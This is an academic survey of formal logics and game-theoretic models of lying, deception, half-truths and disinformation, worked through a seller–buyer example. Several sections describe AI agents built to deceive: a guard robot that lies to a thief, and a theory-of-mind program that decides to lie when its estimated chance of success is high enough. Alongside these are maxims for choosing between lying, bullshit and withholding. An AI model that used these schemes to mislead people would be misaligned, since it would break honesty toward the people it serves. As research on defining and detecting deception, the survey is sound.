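# Formal Models of Lying, Deception and Disinformation Between Agents

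## Lies, deception and disinformation: the terms and the tools

Formal models of deception try to define, in logic or mathematics, what it means for one agent to lie to or mislead another. In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a computer program or, on some accounts, a bird. Philosophers have argued about the definition of lying since Augustine, but the mathematical work is much more recent. It comes from logicians, economists, philosophers of biology and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, traces the computing side back to Alan Turing, whose imitation game calls for a machine that can deceive its interrogator. Definitions became a practical need only later, when programs began to trade and negotiate with other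 programs whose honesty nobody could guarantee.

In everyday speech, the meanings of "lie", "deceive" and "mislead" overlap. A modeller has to choose between them, and much of the disagreement among the formal accounts comes from that choice.

### Lying

The usual starting point is James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it is true. Heidenreich gives the example of a new estate agent who tells a customer that he has been in the trade for more than ten years. Philosophers have attacked all four conditions in this definition.

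The statement condition restricts lying to conventional signs. A person can lie with a nod or a semaphore flag, but not with a wig, a faked limp, a wedding ring on an unmarried hand or an estate agent's expensive suit. Silence counts only where it has an agreed meaning. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror in California was found guilty of perjury after keeping his hand down in response to questions, which the court took as the answer "no".

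The next condition is that the speaker believes the statement is false. The statement can still be true, as in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his guards that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks Gris is somewhere else. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta has lied by saying something true, and he has deceived nobody about where Gris was. Some philosophers find the condition too strict. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker not believe the statement, so someone with no opinion either way can also lie.

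According to the addressee condition, a speaker can lie only to the person he is speaking to. Suppose two gangsters know that the FBI is tapping their telephone, and one tries to deceive the agents by telling the other that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. On the traditional definition, he has not lied to the agents, because he was not speaking to them.

The requirement of an intention to deceive excludes jokes, irony and acting, but it has caused the most trouble. Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he did, but also that the dean punishes only those who confess. He has no hope of changing anyone's mind, yet Carson still calls his statement a lie. Other critics keep the intention to deceive but change what the deception is about. A crime boss who suspects a henchman of informing tells him, "There are no informants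 in my organization." The boss does not expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in their 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive*, based their whole account on this second kind of falsehood, in which the liar misrepresents his own mind by getting the victim to place faith in him. The logical definitions of lying differ on the same point.

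None of the four conditions requires the lie to succeed. If the estate agent lies about the quality of the parquet and the customer turns out to be a carpenter who isn't fooled, the agent has still lied.

### Deceiving

Unlike lying, deceiving requires success. Mahon calls it an achievement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it takes place only if the other person ends up with a false belief, or keeps one that he would otherwise have lost. By this definition, nobody has deceived the carpenter. The definition also has no need for the statement condition, since people can cause false beliefs without stating anything. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Similarly, the estate agent's suit could not be a lie, but it can deceive a customer.

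Dropping the statement condition makes the definition too broad, however. Someone could implant a false belief with a drug or by brain surgery, and few people would call that deception. The evidence condition excludes these cases by requiring that the deceiver bring about evidence and that the victim form the belief from that evidence. In an example that Mahon takes from the literature, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England. If Andrew does it by operating on Ben's brain, he has not deceived him. On this definition, he has not deceived Ben by giving him somebody else's book on the subject either, but he has if he wrote the book himself. Heidenreich uses the same condition to settle who is responsible for a belief. If an estate agent wears a suit to look like an expert, but a customer thinks he is one solely because a friend said so, the agent is not responsible for that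 belief.

In their reviews, Heidenreich holds that deceiving, like lying, requires an addressee, while Mahon holds that deceiving does not. The tapped telephone example seems to support Mahon, since the FBI agents end up just as wrong as they would if the gangster had called them directly.

What else counts as deception is unsettled. Chisholm and Feehan's definition is the broadest. It covers causing another agent to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one, and also allowing any of these to happen, which makes eight forms of deception. The deceiver need not intend any of them. Mahon objects that a person who misses a truth is ignorant rather than mistaken. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia, for example, holds no false belief about it, unlike someone who believes it is Riga. A formal model that counts every loss of accuracy as deception implicitly uses Chisholm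 and Feehan's definition.

Not everyone agrees that a deception must succeed. *Going deep*, a 2025 Monash Lens article by Carlo Kopp, one of the originators of an information-theoretic model of deception, defines a deception as an action or intentional inaction that aims to create or maintain a false belief. This wording includes failed attempts.

### Half-truths, silence, bullshit and disinformation

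Our estate agent may also tell a misleading truth. He truthfully remarks that the parquet is shining brightly and leaves the customer to conclude that it is of high quality. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering", defined as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. Because paltering is active, it differs from withholding, as when the agent says nothing about the noisy neighbours who drove out the last tenant. He avoids lying in both cases. If he keeps silent, the customer may leave with a false belief that the flat is quiet, or may never have thought about the neighbours, and whether the silence counts as deception depends on which side one takes in the disagreement above.

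The technical term "bullshit" comes from Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*. An estate agent is bullshitting when he tells a customer how happy the previous tenants were, though he never met them and has no idea. A liar has to think that he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood around it. A bullshitter hides his indifference to whether what he says is true, and it may well be true. Formal accounts usually replace indifference with a condition that is easier to write down, namely that the speaker believes neither the statement nor its negation. This condition excludes a salesman who believes his own pitch but doesn't care whether it is right. The logician Hans van Ditmarsch calls making statements that meet the condition "bluffing", while the economist Joel Sobel reserves "bluff" for deceptive messages or actions that benefit the sender.

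In common usage, misinformation is false information whatever the motive, and disinformation is information intended to mislead. The *Chicago Tribune*'s headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was misinformation because it was an honest mistake, whereas the person who rewrote the Wikipedia entry on the journalist John Seigenthaler to connect him with the Kennedy assassinations was spreading disinformation. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, finds this usage too narrow. Disinformation can be accurate, as in a television commercial that compared Black Flag Roach Killer with a rival brand and showed nothing literally false, but used roaches bred to resist the rival's poison. People can also spread it without meaning to deceive. Many who spread conspiracy theories believe them, while the websites that carry the theories gain readers by doing so. Fallis therefore defines disinformation as misleading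 information that has the *function* of misleading. It may have that function by design or because its source systematically benefits from people being misled, and it need not fool anyone on a given occasion. He also limits it to things that represent the world as being some way, which includes the Allies' fake radio traffic before D-Day but excludes their rubber tanks, a different kind of deception.

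In *Knowledge and Disinformation* (2023), Mona Simion moves further from common usage by defining disinformation as any content with a disposition to generate ignorance under normal conditions. Such content need not be false or intended to mislead. Simion accepts that fact-checking is therefore not enough to track disinformation.

### A seller, a buyer and three tools

Applying the mathematical accounts to one small case makes them easier to compare. A seller offers a second-hand machine that is sound with probability 0.3 and faulty with probability 0.7. The seller knows which it is, but the buyer knows only the probabilities. She buys if she thinks the probability that it is sound is at least 0.5, which is the sensible rule if she would gain as much from a sound machine as she would lose from a faulty one. The seller wants a sale in either case. Without a message from him, her estimate stays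 at 0.3 and she does not buy, so he has a reason to say something.

Logicians describe the situation with a belief operator, $B$. If *p* is the sentence "the machine is sound", then $B_b\,p$ means that the buyer believes *p*, and $B_s\,p$ means that the seller does. Operators can be nested, so $B_b B_s\,p$ means that the buyer believes that the seller believes *p*. Moving the negation sign $\neg$ ("not") changes the meaning. The formula $B_b \neg p$ means that the buyer believes the machine is faulty, while $\neg B_b\,p$ means only that the buyer does not believe it is sound.

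A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, gives these formulas a meaning. It consists of a set of possible worlds and, for each agent, arrows from every world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. At a given world, an agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent's arrows reach from there. This example needs only two worlds, one where the machine is sound and one where it is faulty. The seller has one arrow from each world, back to itself, while the buyer has arrows from each world to both. Suppose the machine is faulty. The seller believes that it is faulty, because his arrow reaches only the faulty world. The buyer believes neither *p* nor its negation, because her arrows reach both worlds. She does believe that the seller knows the answer, since he has a correct belief in each world she considers possible.

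Redrawing the buyer's arrows so that they all lead to the sound world gives the state of a credulous receiver, one who takes messages at face value, after the seller has said "it is sound". In the faulty world, she now falsely believes *p*. She also falsely believes that the seller is honest, because he believes *p* in the only world she considers possible. Frankfurt noticed, without using diagrams, that someone who believes a lie about the money in a liar's pocket likewise has one false belief about the pocket and another about the liar's mind.

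Worlds and arrows yield belief, disbelief or suspense, but the buyer's rule needs a number. Bayes' rule supplies it. The rule turns her prior, the probability before the message, into a posterior, the probability after it. For a message *m*:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(m \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(m \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}$$

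What the buyer infers from the word "sound" depends on how she assumes sellers behave. Suppose she knows that sellers of sound machines always say "sound", and that sellers of faulty ones say it one time in five and otherwise admit the fault. When she hears "sound", her posterior probability that the machine is sound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, and she buys. If sellers of faulty machines also said "sound" every time, her posterior would be 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, the same as her prior, and she would learn nothing from hearing it.

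Game theorists study which habits could last. In a sender–receiver game, the sender learns the state (here, the condition of the machine) and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and then acts. If messages do not directly affect anyone's payoff, economists call them cheap talk. An equilibrium consists of two strategies, each a best response to the other, and beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

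Honesty is not an equilibrium between this seller and this buyer. If she trusted the word "sound", the owner of a faulty machine would use it. Lying one time in five is not an equilibrium either, because the lie works and he would tell it every time. If every seller says "sound", the buyer's belief stays at 0.3 and she refuses to buy. Bayes' rule gives no posterior for "faulty", because no seller ever says it. Provided that she would also refuse on hearing "faulty", neither side can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

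No equilibrium of the cheap-talk game does better for the seller. Whatever the state, he picks a message with the best chance of a sale. If any message could lead to a sale, every message he uses would therefore be equally likely to do so, and the buyer's posterior would have to be at least 0.5 after each of them. But the posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, must average to the prior, which is 0.3. So there is no sale, even when the machine is sound and the seller truthfully says so.

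### Three disputes

The tools leave open whether deception requires an intention. Payoffs can show that the seller profits from a false belief, but not that he intends to produce one. Most philosophers of lying would insist on this distinction, and some logics have an operator for intention as well as one for belief. Fallis, by contrast, discusses birds and squirrels whose false alarm calls scare others away from food. He doubts that the callers intend others to believe anything, but they still benefit by eating the food left behind.

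Theorists also disagree about whether to call it deception when a lie misleads a receiver who reasons without error. In the equilibrium above, the patter doesn't mislead the buyer, because she expects it and discounts it completely. In the one-in-five case, lies do mislead her, even though she knows the sellers' habits exactly and applies Bayes' rule correctly. In 14 of every 100 encounters (0.7 × 0.2), she hears "sound" about a faulty machine, raises her probability that it is sound from 0.3 to 0.68, and buys it. Her probabilities are right on average over many encounters, but in those 14 a false statement has moved her away from the truth.

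A detector may not be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake by the words alone, since a lying seller and a mistaken one may say the same thing about the same broken gearbox. Fallis remarks that the clues that someone is lying are likely to differ from the clues that he does not know what he is talking about. What a detector should look for also depends on whether the definition it uses refers to an aim, a benefit to the sender, or an effect on the receiver's beliefs. People often catch particular liars, but it is much less clear that one procedure could work for every agent, since some agents may adapt their behaviour to it.

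## Axiomatic logics of belief, intention and communication

One group of formal accounts defines dishonesty by the speaker's beliefs and intentions. On these accounts, a seller who says "it is sound" about a faulty machine lies because of what he believes and what he intends the buyer to believe, whether or not she believes him. The belief operator $B$ alone cannot express this, because the formula must also cover what he says and intends. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) therefore introduces BIC, a logic of belief, intention and communication, and uses it to define four kinds of dishonesty.

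### The logic BIC

BIC has two operators besides $B$. The formula $I_s\,\varphi$ means that the seller intends $\varphi$, and $C_{sb}\,\varphi$ means that he communicates $\varphi$ to the buyer, in words or otherwise. Both can be nested with $B$, so $I_s B_b\,p$ means that he intends her to believe that the machine is sound. Each operator has its own arrows in the Kripke model. The seller's intention arrows, for example, lead to the worlds that fit what he intends.

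The table gives the axioms for the seller, but they hold for every agent. The letters $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any sentences, $\wedge$ for "and", $\to$ for "if … then", and $\bot$ for a contradiction.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| $B_s\varphi \wedge B_s(\varphi\to\psi) \to B_s\psi$ | He believes whatever follows from his beliefs. |
| $\neg B_s\bot$ | He believes no contradiction. |
| $B_s\varphi \to B_sB_s\varphi$ | If he believes something, he believes that he does. |
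| $\neg B_s\varphi \to B_s\neg B_s\varphi$ | If he doesn't believe something, he believes that he doesn't. |
| $I_s\varphi \wedge I_s(\varphi\to\psi) \to I_s\psi$ | He intends whatever follows from his intentions. |
| $\neg I_s\bot$ | He intends no contradiction. |
| $C_{sb}\varphi \wedge C_{sb}(\varphi\to\psi) \to C_{sb}\psi$ | He communicates whatever follows from what he communicates. |
| $\neg C_{sb}\bot$ | He communicates no contradiction. |
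| $I_s\varphi \to B_sI_s\varphi$ | He is aware of his intentions. |
| $\neg I_s\varphi \to B_s\neg I_s\varphi$ | He is aware of what he doesn't intend. |
| $C_{sb}\varphi \to B_sC_{sb}\varphi$ | He is aware of what he communicates. |
| $\neg C_{sb}\varphi \to B_s\neg C_{sb}\varphi$ | He is aware of what he leaves out. |
| $C_{sb}\varphi \to I_sC_{sb}\varphi$ | He communicates only what he intends to. |
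| $\neg C_{sb}\varphi \to I_s\neg C_{sb}\varphi$ | He leaves things out only on purpose. |

The rest of the system consists of ordinary propositional logic and a rule that every agent believes, intends and communicates every theorem. One odd result is that a silent seller still "communicates" that the machine is either sound or not sound. Sakama and colleagues keep the rule because without it the axioms would not match the Kripke models exactly.

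The axioms allow false beliefs, since without them nobody could be deceived. But the axioms about consequences are heavily idealised. The first implies that the buyer believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Sakama and colleagues name this property, logical omniscience, as an important limitation. Under the matching axiom for communication, if a forty-page manual logically implies that the machine is faulty, a seller who hands it over has communicated the fault, however hard it is to find. The last axiom in the table also rules out his forgetting to mention something.

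### Four kinds of dishonesty

The seller's lie is a conjunction of three conditions:

$$\text{LIE}_{sb}(p) \;=\; C_{sb}\,p \;\wedge\; B_s\neg p \;\wedge\; I_sB_b\,p$$

The seller tells the buyer that the machine is sound, believes that it is not, and intends her to believe that it is. These conditions formalize the traditional definition of lying, which misses the case of a crime boss who tells an informer that there are no informants, because he does not intend the informer to believe the statement. Sakama and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which $I_sB_bB_s\,p$ replaces the last condition, so that the speaker intends the hearer to believe that *he* believes the statement. If asserting a sentence also communicates that one believes it, then every lie under the second version is also a lie under the first, about the speaker's own belief.

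A seller usually lies to get something. In a "lie with an objective", he intends the buyer to reach some further belief, here that she should buy:

$$I_sB_b\,\text{buy} \wedge \neg B_sB_b\,\text{buy} \wedge B_sB_b(p\to\text{buy}) \wedge B_s\neg p \wedge C_{sb}\,p$$

He does not believe that she already wants to buy, but he believes that she accepts "if it is sound, I should buy it". The formula does not require him to care whether she believes the lie itself. For example, a woman who tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove may not care whether he believes this, provided he concludes that she can't talk.

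In symbols, bullshit is $C_{sb}\,p \wedge \neg B_s\,p \wedge \neg B_s\neg p$. A seller who says the machine is sound without ever having switched it on meets this condition. The speaker need not intend to convince anyone. A financial consultant who charges by the hour may not care whether the client believes his advice to buy shares, but a salesman on commission does care, and the paper calls what he says "intentional bullshit".

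An agent $s$ withholds $\varphi$ from $b$ when $s$ believes $\varphi$, does not communicate it to $b$, and intends that $b$ not believe it: $\neg C_{sb}\,\varphi \wedge B_s\,\varphi \wedge I_s\neg B_b\,\varphi$. The owner of a faulty machine who keeps quiet about the fault withholds $\neg p$ in this sense, and a householder who won't tell a burglar where the silver is withholds its location. BIC treats the two cases alike because it has no operator for obligation and so cannot distinguish information the hearer is owed from information he isn't.

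The half-truth needs the longest formula. Let $r$ be "a mechanic serviced the machine last month", which the seller believes. He tells a half-truth on $r$ to reach $p$ when

$$C_{sb}\,r \wedge B_s\,r \wedge I_sB_b\,r \wedge \neg B_sB_b\,p \wedge B_sB_b(r\to p) \wedge B_s\neg p \wedge \neg C_{sb}\neg p \wedge I_sB_b\,p$$

The first three conditions make the remark about the mechanic sincere. Under the others, the speaker expects his listener to infer soundness from it, believes that this inference leads to a falsehood, and lets her make it. In the paper's own example, John tells his girlfriend that he has a permanent position but doesn't add that the company is almost bankrupt.

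### What the axioms prove

No utterance can be both sincere and a lie. A sincere statement of $p$ requires $B_s\,p$, and a lie requires $B_s\neg p$. Since $\neg p$ is equivalent to $p\to\bot$, the consequence axiom for belief yields $B_s\bot$, which the consistency axiom forbids. The proof uses nothing about communication or intention, but it depends on the assumption that people never hold contradictory beliefs. By a similar argument, anything a speaker communicates with the intention of being believed is exactly one of three things: sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit.

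Some of the other theorems are less obvious. For example, a conjunction is a lie if the speaker lies about either part, as when the seller truthfully gives the machine's age but lies about its condition. However, a conjunction can be a lie without both parts being lies. An applicant who claims to be good at typing and technical writing, but is good only at typing, is not lying about the typing.

Under these definitions, two statements that are bullshit but not lies can form a lie when conjoined. Suppose the seller knows that either the gearbox or the pump is broken but doesn't know which. He says that the gearbox is fine and that the pump is fine. Each statement is bullshit, but he believes that their conjunction is false, so the conjunction is a lie if he intends the buyer to believe both.

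Every lie involves withholding, because a speaker who communicates $p$ cannot also communicate $\neg p$. By intending the buyer to believe $p$, he also intends her not to believe $\neg p$. A speaker who tells a half-truth likewise withholds the truth about its conclusion.

The introspection axioms imply that a liar always believes he is lying. They also imply that nobody can bullshit about his own beliefs, because he always knows whether he has them, though he can still lie about them. With BIC's added assumption that nobody intends to lose a belief he holds, lying to oneself becomes contradictory, but bullshitting oneself remains possible.

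Sakama and colleagues' commentary on half-truths does not match their formulas. They write that two half-truths need not combine into a larger one, since a hearer who would draw the false conclusion from either truth alone might not draw it from both. That is a fair description of half-truths in life, but it does not follow from their definition. A buyer who believes "if serviced, then sound" must also believe "if serviced and leaking oil, then sound", because an ordinary if-then statement still holds when conditions are added to its first part. So a seller who says the car was serviced and then discloses the oil leak is still telling a half-truth under the formula. Their 2010 version was more accurate because, as Heidenreich reports, the hearer drew the conclusion only if she did not already believe the opposite.

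### Earlier definitions

Logicians had been writing such formulas for some years. Firozabadi and colleagues (1998) wanted to keep fraud out of trade procedures and defined deception as one component of fraud. Meggle (2000) defined deception, O'Neill (2003) both deception and lying, and Caminada (2009) lying and bullshit. Heidenreich checked these definitions, and BIC's 2010 definition of lying, against the philosophers' conditions for lying and deceiving. The conditions for deceiving require success and replace the statement with evidence. In the table, $E_s$ means "the seller brings it about that", and $m$ is whatever he says as evidence.

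| Notion | Account | Formula | Heidenreich's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | O'Neill | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s\neg p$ | Wrong intention |
| Lie | Caminada | $C_s\,p \wedge B_s\neg p$ | No addressee, no intention |
| Lie | Sakama and colleagues | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s\neg p \wedge I_sB_b\,p$ | None |
| Deception | Firozabadi and colleagues | $B_s\neg p \wedge E_sB_b\,p$ | No intention, no evidence |
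| Deception | Meggle | $I_sB_b\,p \wedge B_s\neg p \wedge C_{sb}\,m \wedge B_s(C_{sb}\,m\to B_b\,p) \wedge (C_{sb}\,m\to B_b\,p)$ | Requires a statement |
| Deception | O'Neill | $I_sB_b\,p \wedge B_s\neg p \wedge B_b\,p$ | No evidence |

O'Neill's definition of lying includes an intention implicitly, through his operator $C$, because communicating $p$ involves intending the hearer to believe that the speaker believes $p$. Heidenreich considers this the wrong intention, but it is the same one the crime boss has, and Mahon's second definition of lying accepts it. Whether it is the wrong intention therefore depends on which philosophical definition is used as the standard. O'Neill's definition of deception has a clearer defect, which Sakama and colleagues also notice. If the buyer has always thought that the machine is sound, and the seller knows it isn't but wants her to go on thinking so,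 all three conditions hold before he says anything.

Caminada considered adding an intention to deceive but decided that the simpler formula was sufficient. Under that formula, a seller who jokes that his machine runs on moonlight has lied.

Firozabadi and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their formula states the result but omits how the seller achieved it. Their alternative versions, which replace "brings about" with "attempts to bring about", also lose the success condition. In 2001 Jones and Firozabadi added the missing evidence. In their version, the seller gets the buyer to believe that he has produced something, such as a certificate, that counts by trade convention as showing that the machine ought to be sound, and she concludes that it is. This version lacks only the intention, which Heidenreich considers a minor fault because philosophers dispute whether deception needs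 one.

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalised all eight of Chisholm and Feehan's forms of deception. The eight forms come from three binary choices: the seller says $p$ or fails to say $\neg p$, he brings about the buyer's state of mind or lets it continue, and that state is believing $p$ or not believing $\neg p$. These formulas lack the evidence condition. In Heidenreich's final count, the only definition of lying that meets every condition is the one BIC uses, and no definition of deception meets them all.

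### From intention to success

None of BIC's four definitions depends on what happens to the hearer, and for lying that is as it should be. To get from dishonesty to deception, Sakama and colleagues sketch an extension with a causal arrow:

$$\text{DecLie}_{sb}(p) \;=\; \text{LIE}_{sb}(p) \Rightarrow B_b\,p$$

The causal arrow holds only if the seller lied, the buyer believes $p$, and she believes it because of the lie. A lie that fails to convince her is therefore only an attempted deception. An ordinary if-then would not work here, because it is true whenever the seller doesn't lie. Similar formulas cover deception by intentional bullshit, by withholding and by half-truth.

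The formula still does not require $p$ to be false. Sartre's prisoner lied about where his comrade was hiding, and the guards believed him because he said it, so by this definition he deceived them, even though what they came to believe was true. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, and adding $\neg p$ to the formula would make it match that description. Heidenreich's conditions would not have revealed the omission, because they require only that the deceiver think the belief false.

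Causal claims of this kind also differ from the theorems of BIC in that a new premise can overturn them, as when it cancels a prediction that a lie will work. "The seller said it was sound, so she believed him" is a reasonable inference until one learns that she had just inspected the gearbox. Sakama and Caminada therefore describe deception as a form of reasoning about causation that is inherently nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove old conclusions.

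In another account, from 2015, Sakama treated the lie as an event that changes beliefs, an idea he took from van Ditmarsch. According to Fowler, Thieme and Licato in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, one of the account's axioms states that a credulous hearer responds to a lie as she would to a truthful announcement of the same sentence.

### Which dishonesty to choose

Sakama and colleagues propose maxims for a seller who has decided to mislead the buyer. He should lie, bullshit or withhold information no more than his objective requires. He should also prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, whenever the preferred method would work. Their reasons are partly moral and partly prudential. A liar plants a belief he thinks is false, a bullshitter may happen to be right, and a person who withholds information adds no falsehood. Bigger lies are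 also easier to detect and restrict what the liar can say later.

The ranking also indicates how far a speaker can be trusted. A lawyer may tell half-truths for a client and keep quiet about damaging facts without being willing to lie. Someone caught in a half-truth might therefore still be trustworthy when he asserts something outright, whereas someone caught lying is presumably capable of the other forms of deception too. This holds only among agents who follow the maxims, and the ranking is based on the speaker's conduct rather than the harm done. The buyer who pays for a faulty machine after hearing about the mechanic loses as much as one who was told a lie.

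The maxims, as formalized, are also trivially true. Under the maxim of preferring bullshit to lies, a seller does not lie if he believes that either a lie or bullshit would bring the buyer to his objective. Suppose that he does lie, with the objective that the buyer believe she should buy. By the introspection axioms, he believes that he is telling this lie with this objective. If he also believes that the lie makes her believe she should buy, he must believe that she believes this, but the definition of a lie with an objective requires that he not believe so. A seller who expects his lie to work can therefore never tell it, whatever his alternatives, and every seller satisfies the maxim. The maxims for the other forms are trivially true for the same reason.

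This happens because BIC has only one moment. "She does not believe it yet" and "she will believe it when I have spoken" describe different times, but BIC has to represent them as simultaneous. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit the hearer's change of belief better. They leave it out because whether someone lies depends only on his own mind when he speaks. That is reasonable for the basic definition of a lie, but not for objectives and plans. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, instead models the change of belief and leaves out the speaker's intention.

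### Programs that plan a deception

Fowler and colleagues use the cognitive event calculus, a logic that tracks how events make facts true or false and has operators for belief, intention and speech. They assign a time to every belief, so $B(b, t_2, \varphi)$ means that agent $b$ believes $\varphi$ at time $t_2$. They work from rules of inference alone, without possible worlds.

Their example is a robot that guards a university laboratory and has the key. A thief asks for it, and the robot has orders to avoid conflict. Its goal is for the thief to stop asking. He would stop if he believed the robot didn't have the key, and a suitable story is that it gave the key to the building's secretary. In the twelve-line proof, the robot starts out intending to deceive the thief and tells him the story at $t_1$. The thief believes it at $t_2$, forms the intention to stop asking at $t_3$ and acts on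 it at $t_4$. An automated reasoner called MATR carried out the same proof.

The contradiction in BIC's maxims does not arise here because the beliefs have dates. However, the plan depends on generous assumptions. The proof takes the story about the secretary as given, and the paper offers only tests for rejecting bad stories, such as those that contradict what the thief already believes. The thief adopts any statement consistent with his beliefs, so he would accept every claim he could not check. The rule for declaring success requires that the robot performed an act of deceiving and that the thief did what the robot wanted, but not that the first caused the second. The deception would therefore count as successful even if a fire alarm had driven the thief away.

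A planner has to predict what its target will infer, so it needs a model of the target's beliefs and desires, which psychologists call a theory of mind. Sarkadi argues in *Deception* that observing behaviour cannot replace such a model. If someone who hates tea drinks it every day in front of a friend, a friend who goes by behaviour alone will conclude that they like it. In Sarkadi's basic scheme, the deceiver believes $\neg p$, knows that the target accepts $p\to q$, and says $p$ so that the target will conclude $q$.

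Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) implemented the scheme as a program in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. Here the seller and the buyer replace the paper's deceiver, Donald, and interrogator, Ivan. The buyer asks whether the machine is sound ($p$). The seller wants her to believe that it is worth buying ($q$) and knows that she accepts $p\to q$. He first simulates telling the truth and finds that she would not conclude $q$, then simulates saying that the machine is sound and finds that she would.

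Before lying, the seller estimates his chance of success by multiplying the buyer's trust in him, his skill at reading that trust and his confidence in his model of her mind. In the paper's worked example, these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, giving about 0.26. A "reckless" deceiver lies if the result is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75, so a cautious seller truthfully says that the machine is faulty. But this buyer is "sceptical", so she believes an answer only if her trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite. She therefore concludes that the machine is sound and buys it. A reckless seller would have lied, and she would have disbelieved him and correctly concluded that the machine was faulty.

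Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and conclude that sceptics can end up believing what a deceiver wants without any effort on his part. By their own definition this isn't deception, since they define deception as an intention and exclude outcomes that the deceiver did not reason his way to. The outcome also depends heavily on the rule that sceptics believe the opposite of what they are told. If trust is the chance that an answer is true, a buyer with a trust of 0.7 believes the opposite of something that is probably true. A more ordinary sceptic would ignore the answer and keep her existing opinion. Because no factor exceeds 1, the estimate can never be higher than the buyer's trust. A cautious seller therefore lies only to buyers who trust him enough to believe him, and his lies never fail if he judges their trust correctly.

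The team implemented the model in Jason, a language for programming agents that labels each belief with its source, so a buyer's program can record "car 1 is safe" as something the seller said. An agent that receives a question estimates what the asker would infer from each answer, and lies if the estimate is high enough. The paper gives no method for calculating trust, skill or confidence. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac raise a broader objection about what such programs represent. They argue that to recognise deception and reason about it, an agent needs explicit norms of behaviour and distinct classes of motive as well as a theory of mind.

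### Degrees of belief

In Sarkadi's program, probabilities determine which answer an agent gives or accepts, but the agent's beliefs are all or nothing, as in BIC. Such beliefs poorly describe the buyer whose sellers lie one time in five, since she buys at a probability of 0.68.

If "believes" means "thinks more likely than not", she believes $p$, but the axioms fail. Suppose the gearbox and the pump each have an independent 0.6 chance of being sound. She then believes that each is sound, so BIC requires her to believe that both are. But the chance that both are sound is only 0.36, so she also believes that at least one is broken. These beliefs contradict each other, which violates the consistency axiom.

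The axioms hold if "believes" means "is certain". On that reading, however, a seller who is 90 per cent sure that his machine is faulty, and calls it sound, is bullshitting rather than lying, just like a seller who never switched the machine on. The buyer paid for a faulty machine because of what the seller told her, but she is only 68 per cent sure that it is sound. She therefore does not believe that it is sound, and under the definition of deception by lying, nobody has deceived her.

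## Lies as changes to a model of what agents believe

BIC describes a single moment, so it cannot represent how the buyer's beliefs change when the seller speaks. Dynamic epistemic logics can, because they treat an announcement as an operation that turns one Kripke model into another, and their formulas can describe what the agents believe in the new model. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch gives a version for agents who lie to each other. He finds it strange that Sakama and colleagues did not treat lying as an operation, because making some statements about beliefs changes whether they are true.

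### Honest statements, lies and bullshit

The logic classifies a statement by what the speaker believes when he makes it. "Bluffing" is van Ditmarsch's term for bullshit.

| The seller's announcement of $\varphi$ | Precondition | Example: he says "it is sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $B_s\varphi$ | He thinks it is sound. |
| Lying | $B_s\neg\varphi$ | He thinks it is faulty. |
| Bluffing | $\neg(B_s\varphi \vee B_s\neg\varphi)$ | He has never switched it on. |

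A seller with consistent beliefs always meets exactly one of these conditions. An announcement is "truthful" here if the seller believes it, so a seller who wrongly thinks his machine is sound is being truthful when he says it is. Van Ditmarsch considered adding a requirement that the buyer find the lie believable, or that the seller expect her to. He rejected both because an unconvincing lie is still a lie and speakers often don't know what their hearers will find believable.

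Some systems exclude dishonesty from the start. In FIPA-ACL, a language for messages between programs, the sender of an "inform" message must believe its content. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) explains that this makes every well-formed "inform" message sincere, so modeling lying requires relaxing the condition.

Lying is harder to distinguish from bullshit when people talk about their own beliefs. As in BIC, the seller who never switched the machine on is bullshitting if he says "it is sound" but lying if he says "I believe it is sound". Yet both statements affect the buyer in the same way. Van Ditmarsch would rather call both bluffing, so he removes the redundant "I believe" before classifying a statement and proves that this is always possible.

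### What the lie does to the model

The best-known logic of public announcements, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, works by deleting worlds. When a reliable source announces that the machine is sound, the worlds where it is faulty disappear. A lie cannot work like this, because it would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch instead adapts a method that Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld proposed in 1997, which keeps all the worlds and deletes arrows. When the seller announces $\varphi$, he keeps his own arrows, and the buyer loses every arrow that leads to a world where he does not believe $\varphi$:

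$$R'_s = R_s \qquad\qquad R'_b = \{(w,v)\in R_b : B_s\varphi \text{ is true at } v\}$$

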